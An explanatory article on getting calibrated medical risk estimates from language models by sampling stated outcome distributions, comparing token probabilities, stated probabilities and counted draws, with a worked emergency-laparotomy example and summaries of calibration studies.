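# Getting calibrated medical risk estimates from language models by sampling outcome distributions

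## What it means to get a risk estimate by sampling

Clinical risk prediction means estimating a patient's risk, which is the probability of a given outcome, such as death or a return to hospital, within a stated time. Doctors usually get this probability from a statistical formula fitted to the records of earlier patients. Someone can also describe the patient in ordinary words to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a probability. But the model picks its words partly at random, so the same question about the same patient can produce 8% the first time and 20% the next. One response is to ask the model several times for an outcome distribution (a set of probabilities, adding to 1, that covers everything that could happen to the patient) and average the answers.

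### Why a doctor wants a number

Suppose a woman of 74 with a perforated bowel has just had an emergency laparotomy, an operation in which surgeons open the abdomen. In England and Wales, 8.1% of patients died within 30 days of this operation in the year from April 2023, according to the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025). In *Beyond high-risk* (2023), an analysis of the same audit's earlier records, only 3.2% of the 161,337 patients had a predicted risk of death above one half. So for nearly everyone who has this operation, "will survive" is the best single guess.

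A prediction that a patient will probably live is also of little use to a hospital deciding who gets a critical care bed. A laparotomy patient counts as high risk once her predicted 30-day risk of death reaches 5%, and guidance cited by the Royal College of Anaesthetists recommends critical care for high-risk patients. Frailty or a doctor's judgement can also put a patient in that group. A woman with an 11% risk of death within 30 days therefore belongs in critical care even though she will probably live. The label "high risk" also hides large differences between patients. In *Beyond high-risk*, 43% of patients with a predicted 30-day mortality of 50 to 59% were alive after 90 days, compared with 17% of those at 80% or more. A risk estimate also needs a time limit, because everyone's risk of death eventually reaches 100%.

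The risk at which a doctor should act depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Surgeons choosing between conservative and more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour often use a 10% risk of cancer as their threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that at this threshold, up to nine women with benign tumours have the bigger operation for each woman with a malignant one. Clinicians from different countries named thresholds from 5% to 40%. They can all use a probability, but a yes-or-no answer suits only those who share the threshold built into it. The biostatistician Frank Harrell argued in *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017) that such an answer mixes a prediction with a decision, and so takes the weighing of errors away from the people who have to live with them. A probability also gives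 the chance that a decision is wrong. If the risk of disease is 0.1 and the doctor does not treat, there is a 0.1 chance that this is a mistake.

Some work has asked language models for a yes-or-no answer about risk. *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* describes a prompt that gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a clinical note from a patient's first day in hospital. The model had to reply with one word, "Yes" if the note suggested a risk of in-hospital death and "No" if it did not. Every inpatient has some risk of death, so the answer depends on a threshold that the prompt did not state.

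### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through a single step of writing in detail. The model takes all the text so far, meaning the user's request plus whatever it has already written, and computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

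$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the user can often set.

Hydari and Iqbal work through an example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ the exponentials of these scores are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, roughly 19.13, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The program then draws a random number between 0 and 1. It selects the first token if the number is below 0.637, the second if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. As Grover (2025) notes in *Reliability Under Randomness*, a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as the model learned them. A higher temperature evens them out (at $T = 2$ the first token's probability falls to 0.453), and a lower one makes the highest-scoring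 token more likely.

The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. This process repeats until the answer is complete. Under controlled conditions, the same text gives the same scores, so the randomness that matters here comes from drawing each token.

A model that writes "died: 0.08" samples those tokens as it would any others, so the number depends partly on chance. Suppose it has written "0." and the next token is a single digit. If "0" and "1" are both likely, drawing "1" instead of "0" turns a risk below 10% into one of 10% or more. Earlier draws also matter, because the model computes the scores for later tokens from the text so far. If it has already given recovery a low probability, the probabilities of the remaining outcomes must add up to more. If the model writes out some reasoning before the numbers, one different word near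 the start can change the rest of the argument.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Describe the patient. The description holds what the doctor knows at the moment of prediction and nothing from later. It should also name the population, for instance adults having emergency laparotomy in English hospitals. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, open their prompts this way because one set of risks cannot in general be right for several populations at once.

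2. List the outcomes. They must exclude each other and between them cover every case, or the probabilities have no reason to add to 1. For the woman of 74 the list has three entries. "Died" means dead by day 30, whether or not she went home and came back first. "Readmitted" means alive on day 30 after at least one return to hospital. "Recovered" is shorthand for everything else, alive on day 30 with no readmission, and so includes a patient still on the ward after the operation. Without such definitions a patient who is readmitted on day 12 and dies on day 20 would count twice.

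3. Request a stated distribution, that is, a probability for each outcome, written out as numbers in one answer.

4. Repeat the request in fresh contexts. Each request starts a new conversation with the same text. If the second request followed the first in one conversation, the first answer would be part of the text behind the second, and the model could simply repeat it or adjust it. The temperature has to be high enough for the answers to vary, otherwise the repeats add nothing.

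5. Pool the answers, which means combining the several distributions into one. The plainest way is to average the probabilities outcome by outcome.

6. Test the pooled risks against what happened to real patients, and correct them if they are off.

Five requests about the woman of 74 might return these (equally invented) distributions:

| Answer | Recovered | Readmitted | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
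| 1 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The 11% is the average of the five rows. A doctor who asked only once could have got any one of them. At a hospital with a 10% threshold for critical care, the patient would qualify under three of the five answers.

Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, but there seems to be no study that runs the whole sequence on medical cases and compares it with the alternatives. The sequence is best seen as a reasonable proposal with evidence for some of its parts.

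### Risk, confidence and variation

Work of this kind throws up three sorts of percentage, and it is easy to take one for another.

The risk concerns the patient. Among many 74-year-old women with the same description, some die within 30 days and others do not. Even a perfect predictor given only that description would estimate a probability well away from 0 and 1, because the description does not determine who dies. Cruz and colleagues build their tests on cases where the known facts do not determine the outcome, and they point out that the outcome becomes more uncertain as the prompt supplies fewer facts. Most tests of language models instead use questions with one correct answer, where an accurate model must be highly confident to be calibrated.

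Confidence is the probability that a model's answer is correct. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) uses this definition for answers to mathematics problems, and it also suits many medical questions. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt for the most likely diagnoses of a patient with a mouth lesion, each with the probability that it is correct. Whether the lesion is a squamous cell carcinoma is already settled, so the uncertainty comes only from what the guesser doesn't know.

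For some questions, a model's confidence in its answer is the same number as its estimate of the patient's risk or chance of survival. If the model answers "she will survive" with 89% confidence, the answer is right exactly when she survives, so 89% is also her estimated chance of survival. The two numbers differ when the answer is itself a risk. A model can write that the risk of death is 11% and that it is 90% confident in this figure. The 90% is not her chance of dying, but a script that extracts percentages from replies could easily record it as such.

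The five answers put the risk of death anywhere from 0.05 to 0.20. This range describes variation in the model's output and is not a margin of error around the true risk. It depends on the wording of the request and on the temperature, and lowering the temperature would narrow it without adding any information about the patient. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) formally separates the model's credence that an answer is correct from how often sampling produces that answer, using a different function for each. The two functions are equal only under a further condition, tied to a particular temperature.

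In practice, how consistently a model gives an answer can differ a lot from how likely that answer is to be correct. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 usable trivia questions to two models, then asked each question three more times. One model got nine questions wrong, and on four of them it gave the same wrong answer in all three repeats. The other got eight wrong and did the same on two of them. These counts are small, but Tan and colleagues had already found the pattern common enough to name. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a "self-consistent error" as a wrong answer that 15 further samples all reproduce in meaning.

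Letting the model reason first does not obviously help. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how often two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem matched. The study used two sizes of Qwen3, a model family that can answer with or without written-out reasoning. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's match rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The model was still wrong less often with reasoning.

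The largest medical test supports this, finding no correlation between the consistency of responses and the accuracy of diagnoses. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, collected 912,000 responses from three models, 100 for each combination of model, prompt and case. The cases were 518 medical licensing questions and 90 real patients with rare diseases.

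All of these questions have a single right answer, which a 30-day risk does not, so the evidence applies only by analogy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) is closer to this case. It examined how models describe the likelihood of predicted events in words, and found the descriptions generally consistent but poorly matched to the actual probabilities. The analogy seems safe enough to conclude that if all five answers about the 74-year-old woman had been 0.11, they would not have proved that her risk is 11%. Averaging would not remove an error shared by all the answers, because it only evens out the differences between them.

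### Calibration and discrimination

Checking an estimate like the 11% requires outcomes from many patients, because the woman herself will be either alive or dead on day 30. There are two separate things to look for in those outcomes.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients given a risk of about 20% should go on to have the outcome. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who go on to have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

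A model can be calibrated without ranking patients well, or the reverse. If 81 of 1,000 laparotomy patients die within 30 days, a model that gives every patient a risk of 8.1% is calibrated, as Cruz and colleagues note of any model that always outputs the average rate, but it can't help choose who needs critical care. If a second model ranks the patients very well, dividing all its risks by 100 leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But the patient at 11% now gets a risk of 0.11%, and no one reaches the 5% threshold. Van Calster and colleagues use the same division to show how an ovarian cancer model could keep its AUROC while steering women at extremely high risk away from the surgery they need.

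Real cases are less extreme, but miscalibration can still do considerable harm. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two formulas for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using the records of two million British patients. The formulas discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

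## Choosing how to read a probability from the model

The 11% for the 74-year-old woman was an average of numbers the model wrote in its answers. Other ways of getting a probability from a language model can give a very different figure for the same patient. A program can read the probability that the model assigns internally to an answer such as "yes" (a token probability), or it can ask the model many times which outcome will happen and count the replies. When the model writes numbers, it can write one for the outcome of interest (a stated probability) or one for every outcome (a stated distribution).

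### How the four readouts work

A token probability comes from a question with a short, fixed answer. The prompt describes the patient, asks whether she will die within 30 days, offers "A. Yes" and "B. No", and stops where the letter belongs. The program then reads off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, without drawing anything. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so Cruz and colleagues divide by what the two letters got between them:

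$$\text{risk} = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

If "A" gets 0.06, "B" gets 0.54 and everything else shares the remaining 0.40, the risk is 0.06/0.60, or 10%. With three outcomes and three letters, the same division gives an outcome distribution. The order of the options can also affect the answer, so Cruz and colleagues call the model twice per patient, once with each order, and average the results.

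Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose files are free to download) can see its token probabilities, but a company that offers its model over the internet may not supply them. For this reason, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave Claude and Gemini out of *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* when they chose their models in May 2024.

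A stated probability works with any chatbot and takes one call. The prompt asks for the probability of death within 30 days, and the program extracts the number from the reply. A stated distribution also takes one call, but the answer is longer. For a single yes-or-no outcome the two are nearly the same, since 0.11 for death leaves 0.89 for survival. They differ when there are three or more outcomes, because a stated distribution requires the model to divide the total probability among all of them.

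For the last readout, the program repeatedly asks the model which outcome will happen. Each reply is a single-outcome draw, and the share of "died" draws serves as the risk. This also works with any model, but it needs many calls and gives coarse results. Ten draws can only produce multiples of 10%. If the model answers "died" 11% of the time, there is a 31% chance that ten draws will include no deaths ($0.89^{10} \approx 0.31$).

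Counting is sometimes just a slow way to measure the token probability. If the answer is a single token drawn at a temperature of 1, the shares approach the token probabilities as the number of draws grows. This changes when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning differs from draw to draw. Writing $x$ for the patient's description and $w$ for a piece of reasoning,

$$P(\text{died} \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, P(\text{died} \mid x, w)$$

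A token probability read after the model has reasoned once is $P(\text{died} \mid x, w)$ for that reasoning $w$ alone. Repeated draws, each with its own reasoning, estimate the whole sum over $w$.

### Why exam questions are a lenient test

Most medical comparisons of these readouts measure a model's confidence in its answers to exam questions, where an accurate model should be nearly certain. A tendency towards extreme probabilities therefore does little harm on exams, but it would badly distort estimates of 30-day mortality, where a good predictor has to give many patients risks like 5% or 20%. Exam results can't be used to distinguish a model that can identify uncertain outcomes from one that is merely right most of the time.

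Cruz and colleagues instead use uncertain outcomes from US census records. The main task in their folktexts software package is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, given ten facts about them. The 2024 study tested 17 models on data from 160,000 people. The outcomes are incomes rather than patient risks, and the models are now outdated, but the test has the right structure because the models predict an uncertain outcome from facts about a person. The study compared token probabilities with stated ones using the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies, so 0 is perfect.

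The token probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated, and the kind of miscalibration depended on the model's training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave nearly everyone a probability around 0.5. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests and are what most people use, often gave values near 0 or 1. Both versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B had an AUROC of 0.86, but the base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and the instruction-tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

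Cruz and colleagues tested whether the tuned models' confidence came from the amount of information in the description. They started with only a person's place of birth and race, then added facts two at a time. Both versions of Mixtral 8x7B, the model they used, were less confident with fewer facts, but the tuned version's probabilities were far more spread out at every stage, with a σ of 0.16 to 0.41 against 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

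On the income task, asking instruction-tuned models to state a probability usually gave estimates closer to the true frequencies than token probabilities did, but slightly worse at ranking people. Stated probabilities had a lower ECE in eight of the nine models. They also had a lower AUROC in eight of the nine, with no change in the other. For GPT-4o mini, the ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.83.

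### Exam results favour token probabilities

The best-known medical comparison, *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models* (2024), strongly favors token probabilities. Gu, Desai and colleagues tested six open-weight models on five datasets. Four had exam-style questions in English or Chinese, and the fifth had questions about facts recorded in the notes of 200 real patients, such as whether they smoked or had a job. For each question, the researchers kept the correct option and one wrong one, then asked the model for a letter and the probability that its answer was right.

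The token probability had a higher AUROC than the stated probability in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. The gap was usually between 1 and 5 percentage points, with a maximum of 8.1, and it was larger for smaller models. Rounding caused part of the gap, because the models usually stated probabilities to the nearest tenth, which left many answers tied. Models also sometimes contradicted themselves by choosing one of two options and then giving it a probability below 50%.

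All of this work measured confidence in an answer. Even the questions about real patients had answers written in the notes, so none required predicting a patient's future. Gu and colleagues also reported only accuracy and ranking measures, so their result is little evidence about calibration. They did observe that both kinds of probability tended to be extreme even when the answer was wrong.

Bentegeac and colleagues found a wider gap between stated confidence and token probability in how well each ranked correct answers above incorrect ones. They asked nine models, none newer than 2024, to answer 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and to state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The stated values were nearly all above 80 and came in multiples of five. GPT-3.5 typically reported 100, though it answered only about 60% of the questions correctly. Stated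 confidence had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.70, depending on the model, while the token probability of the chosen letter had one between 0.70 and 0.87.

The practical difference could be large. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, which rounded to 100%, 98% of its answers were correct, compared with 66% below the cut-off. But for GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine models, the advantage in overall error almost disappeared. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1), was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated confidence. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, so it could state high confidence in every answer and still have a low Brier score.

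### Patients are harder

There is much less evidence on real patients, and the token probability performs much worse in it. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, used the records of 660 patients in an American hospital. The task was to estimate each patient's pre-test probability, which is the probability of a disease before diagnostic test results are in. Doctors had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The study concerns present diagnoses rather than future events, but vital signs and blood results aren't enough to establish those diagnoses, so the task is much closer to estimating patient risk than an exam is.

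Two models that are now old, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 70B, did no better than chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated ones. Every token probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave each patient about a one-in-three chance of whatever disease was asked about. The paper's subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", sums up the problem. Training fits a model's token probabilities to how text continues, which doesn't guarantee that they match how often similar patients have sepsis.

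ECE can be misleading on its own. For sepsis, the token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.07 in both models, probably because a constant guess of one third is fairly close to the true rate of 43%. For heart failure, with a true rate of 11%, the same guess produced an ECE of 0.21 in one model and 0.25 in the other.

Stated probabilities were erratic. Llama's had an ECE of 0.77 for heart failure when the description included age, vital signs and laboratory results, but 0.01 when it also included the patient's sex. Sex can't carry that much information about heart failure, so the small change in wording probably shifted the probabilities for nearly every patient. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, ranked patients better on all three diseases after training on the same records.

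Newer models rank patients much better than this. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured patient risk in the strict sense, as the probability that someone in intensive care would die in hospital. Its first experiments tested two open-weight models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, on 3,228 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

These experiments show how much detail the stated numbers lose. When the models answered without reasoning first, just seven values accounted for 75% of the risks that gpt-oss-120b stated and 87% of those from Qwen3-14B. The commonest value alone covered 37% of patients for gpt-oss-120b, or nearly 1,200 people. A hospital with a handful of critical care beds could not use that number to choose among them. Token probabilities were much finer:

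| Model | Distinct stated risks | Distinct token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 55 | 1,375 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37 | 137 |

A finer scale isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Adding random noise to the stated risks would break every tie without improving the ranking. Jang and colleagues rely on Gu and colleagues' exam-style questions for their claim that token probabilities also rank better. The case for using token probabilities on patient risk is therefore plausible, but the evidence is limited.

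Jang and colleagues also tested single stated risks from GPT-5.1, a stronger commercial model, on two other intensive care datasets. For comparison, a rule that gives every patient the average rate $\pi$ has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$. In the first dataset, 14.2% of patients died in hospital, so the rule would score about 0.12. GPT-5.1 scored 0.103, a modest improvement, and its AUROC was 0.84. The second task was to predict whether sepsis would begin within six hours, which happened to 4% of patients. The rule would score about 0.04 on this task, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.084. Its stated risks still ranked patients better than chance (an AUROC of 0.72), but as probabilities they were worse than giving every patient a 4% risk. A correction fitted to patients with known outcomes can repair much of this kind of error, though it can't separate patients who received the same number.

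### Reasoning spoils token probabilities

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and doctors may want to see it. Jang and colleagues found that reasoning first makes the token probability almost useless as a risk estimate. The probability of the more likely outcome was spread between 0.5 and 1 without reasoning, but moved close to 1 for nearly every patient with it. gpt-oss-120b's least certain prediction across the 3,228 patients had a probability of 0.9998.

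This happens because the reasoning often ends with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", which the answer token then repeats. Such a verdict ended 72% of the reasoning texts from gpt-oss-120b and 44% of those from Qwen3-14B. The uncertainty then shows up as different verdicts in different answers. In an example from Jang and colleagues, ten answers about one patient included one that listed only signs of deterioration and predicted death, and another that listed only signs of recovery and predicted survival. In the notation above, $P(\text{died} \mid x, w)$ is near 0 or 1 for each $w$, and only the average over many pieces of reasoning falls in between.

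A model can reason first and still give a graded token probability, but this took training. TRIAGE, the system that gives the paper its name, has a small Qwen3 model write the evidence for each outcome separately, then produce the answer token without stating a verdict first. After training on patients with known outcomes, it had an average ECE of 0.038 over five datasets. That is a good result, but it requires labelled records, and a hospital with thousands of them could also fit an ordinary statistical model. The best of those models ranked patients almost as well as TRIAGE with a tiny fraction of the computation.

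### Counting answers

For a model that reasons first, the share of single-outcome draws that predict the event is the obvious replacement for the token probability, but it requires many draws. Jang and colleagues found that the share needed about 30 draws per patient to rank patients better than one stated risk did, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight than the AUROC to finding the rare patients who die. With only ten draws from gpt-oss-120b, the share had an AUROC of 0.76 and a Brier score of 0.211. A single stated risk had about the same AUROC and a better Brier score of 0.174. In this database, where 13% of patients died, giving everyone the average risk would have produced a Brier score of about 0.11, which is better than either method's.

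A more basic worry about this readout is that a model asked to name one outcome tends to give the most likely one, which for almost every laparotomy patient is survival. It could answer "she will survive" ten times out of ten whether the patient's risk of death is 1% or 30%.

Counting sampled answers looks better when there is a correct answer to find. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows. It sampled 20 answers to each question and used the level of agreement as the model's confidence. All eight models were overconfident, with average confidence 19 to 34 percentage points above accuracy, and larger models were no better in this respect. Agreement was still better calibrated than stated confidence overall, though this varied by model. For Qwen3-VL-8B,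 one of three mid-sized models the paper reports in detail, stated confidence was better calibrated on both yes-or-no and open questions.

Byun and colleagues also counted generated tokens. On yes-or-no questions, ten bare answers took about 29 tokens in total, slightly more than the 26 for one answer with a stated confidence. Ten answers with written reasoning took about 1,460. These counts leave out the prompt, which can include a long patient record and which the model may have to process again at every call.

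*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) includes the most recent commercial models in this group of studies. The study gave each of four models 94 multiple-choice ultrasound cases 20 times and asked them to state their confidence in every answer. It compared three ways of telling right answers from wrong ones: the confidence stated in the first reply, the share of replies that gave the most common answer, and an answer's share of replies multiplied by the average confidence stated with it. The AUROCs were as follows.

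| Model | First stated confidence | Share of replies | Share × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, a single stated confidence was close to worthless, and counting sampled outcomes worked much better. The two methods performed about the same for GPT-5, and the single stated number was slightly better for Claude. With 94 cases, most of these differences are well within the margin of error. The safest reading is that neither method is best for every model, so anyone choosing between them has to test both on the model they plan to use.

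The product also had the lowest ECE for GPT-5, at 0.098, against 0.176 for first stated confidence and 0.206 for the share alone. Some of that gain may come simply from multiplying two numbers below 1, which always gives a smaller number and so helps whenever both are too high. The products also aren't probabilities in the usual sense, because they need not add up to 1. If 12 of 20 replies choose one option with 80% confidence and 8 choose another with 90%, the products are 0.48 and 0.36, which add up to 0.84. For patient outcomes, a stated distribution combines the model's numbers with repeated sampling more cleanly, because every reply covers all the outcomes.

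### Asking for the whole distribution

The main evidence for stated distributions comes from *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025), which compared three requests: one answer with a confidence, two guesses with a probability each, and a full list of possible answers with probabilities that add to 1. All three let the model reason first. For open questions, the full list included "None of the above". Three of the five main datasets were medical, and all five had known correct answers, so the paper again tested confidence in an answer.

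The full distribution had the best AUROC, Brier score and ECE in all four models that the main comparison covers, on both multiple-choice and open questions. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice questions:

| Request | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.734 | 0.197 | 0.178 |
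| Full distribution | 0.760 | 0.163 | 0.136 |

The model's accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from better probabilities, not better answers. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model that gives a single answer never has to consider the alternatives. When it has to divide a fixed total among several answers, it can raise its confidence in one only by lowering its confidence in others.

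They also tested the parts of the request separately. When they stopped asking for the numbers to add to 1, GPT-4.1's ECE on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. Dividing those numbers by their sum afterwards lowered it to 0.109, below the 0.136 from the full request. But on open questions, the same division gave GPT-4.1 a worse AUROC and ECE than the full request did. It seems sensible to ask for a total of 1 and divide only when the numbers in a reply don't add to 1.

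A small Qwen3 model was less well calibrated on olympiad mathematics when it gave a full distribution (ECE 0.305) than when it gave a single confidence (0.239). Wang and colleagues think this is because a model working through a proof step by step reaches one result and has no natural list of alternatives. This problem shouldn't arise for the 74-year-old woman, because the prompt lists every possible outcome. That is a reason to expect the advantage of full distributions to carry over to patient risk, though a test on actual patients would be much more convincing.

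Combining stated distributions over repeated requests also worked well. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues drew up to 16 answers per question at a temperature of 0.8 and added up the confidence given to each option. This was more accurate than counting answers when the model stated full distributions, but less accurate when it stated a single confidence. Using full distributions also matched the strongest rival's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation.

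Averaging may also ease the problem of round numbers. If every reply gives a multiple of 5%, the average of five replies can be any multiple of 1%. It is an open question whether these finer steps would reflect real differences between patients or only chance.

### Which readout to use

The recommendations below assume an instruction-tuned model. The recommendations for stated distributions, and much of the case for token probabilities, are based on evidence from questions with known answers.

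| Situation | Readout | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, no written reasoning, many patients to rank | Token probability, averaged over both orders of the options | Values too close to 0 or 1, or nearly the same for everyone |
| One yes-or-no outcome and a budget of one call | Stated probability | Round numbers and ties |
| Three or more outcomes | Stated distribution | Totals that miss 1, and the same round numbers |
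| Model reasons first, budget of a few calls | Stated distribution from each call, averaged | Errors that all the replies share |
| Model reasons first and can only name an outcome, budget of 30 or more calls | Share of single-outcome draws | Every draw names the likeliest outcome |
| Thousands of patients with known outcomes, and staff who can train models | Token probability from a trained model, compared with an ordinary statistical model | Effort that the simpler model makes unnecessary |

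## Asking for a distribution or asking for a random draw

Most of the language models that researchers have tested are bad at choosing an outcome at random in proportion to its probability, but the same models do much better when asked for the probabilities themselves. If models could choose this way, they would no longer always name the likeliest outcome. Counting a model's answers would then give the patient's risk, and each answer would also serve as a simulated patient for tasks like planning beds.

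### The two requests

Both requests start with the same description of the 74-year-old woman and the same definitions of the three outcomes. A request for a stated distribution could then continue:

> Estimate the probability of each outcome by day 30: recovered, readmitted, died. The three probabilities must add to 1. Reply with the three numbers only.

A request for a random draw could continue:

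> Simulate what happens to this patient by day 30. Choose one of the three outcomes at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Reply with that outcome only.

If the probabilities are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11, the second request should return "died" in about 11 of every 100 calls. The only randomness comes from sampling tokens, so for a one-word answer at a temperature of 1, the instruction works only if the three words have token probabilities of 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11. A model with a good estimate of the risk will still return outcomes at the wrong rates if its token probabilities don't match that estimate.

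### Drawing from a distribution the prompt states

The cleanest test of random drawing gives the model the probabilities, so any error must come from the drawing. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran this test on GPT-4o at a temperature of 1 in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told the model to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model evidently used the percentages only to find the likelier answer. When the target was half 1s and half 5s, it correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it also never answered 5.

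The study measures such misses by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the 70/30 case, the model's shares were 1 for A and 0 for B, so the distance is (|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3|)/2 = 0.3. This is also the share of answers that would have to change from A to B to match the target.

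The measure somewhat understates errors that matter in medicine. If every draw for the 74-year-old woman was "recovered", the distance from 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11 would be 0.36, which sounds moderate, but the estimated risk of death would be zero. For a patient with a 2% risk of death, the distance would be only 0.02 for a model that always answers "survived".

The instruction to randomise seems to have made GPT-4o's choice more lopsided. Without it, the scores for A and B implied odds of about 665 to 1. With the 70/30 instruction, the odds were about 2.5 million to 1, and no temperature the service allows could bring them down to 7 to 3.

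GPT-4o did no better when the prompt asked for something random without specifying a target. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. It answered 7 in 97% of calls when the range was 1 to 10, and heads 85% of the time when asked to flip a coin. When the prompt forbade 42, the model favoured 37 instead, giving that answer in 52% of calls.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, report a similar result for coins. At a temperature of 1, the versions of Gemma, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 they tested answered "heads" every time they were told to flip a fair coin, and GPT-4 did so 89% of the time. People also have a bias toward heads, but a weaker one than most of the models, with about 80% starting with heads when they make up coin flips.

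Results vary widely among later models. Jang, Kim and Lee repeated their tests on five other models. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers between 1 and 100, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls. Across the five models and five stated targets, a plain request for a draw missed by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 cases. GPT-5.4 came within 0.13 of the 70/30 target but missed a target with five options by 0.50. The problem could therefore shrink as models improve, but it isn't safe to assume that a given model is free of it.

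### Ten wordings

Perhaps GPT-4o only needed a better prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee tried eight requests for a single draw and two that asked for the whole distribution, on five targets with two to five options. These are some of the results, averaged over the targets:

| Request | Mean total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| The same, with a warning about the bias | 0.52 |
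| The same, with 20 example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| The same, with a sampling algorithm to follow | 0.48 |
| The same, with steps to reason through silently | 0.43 |
| One list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| The probabilities, with an outside program making the draws | 0.03 |

The other three requests for a single draw scored between 0.47 and 0.50.

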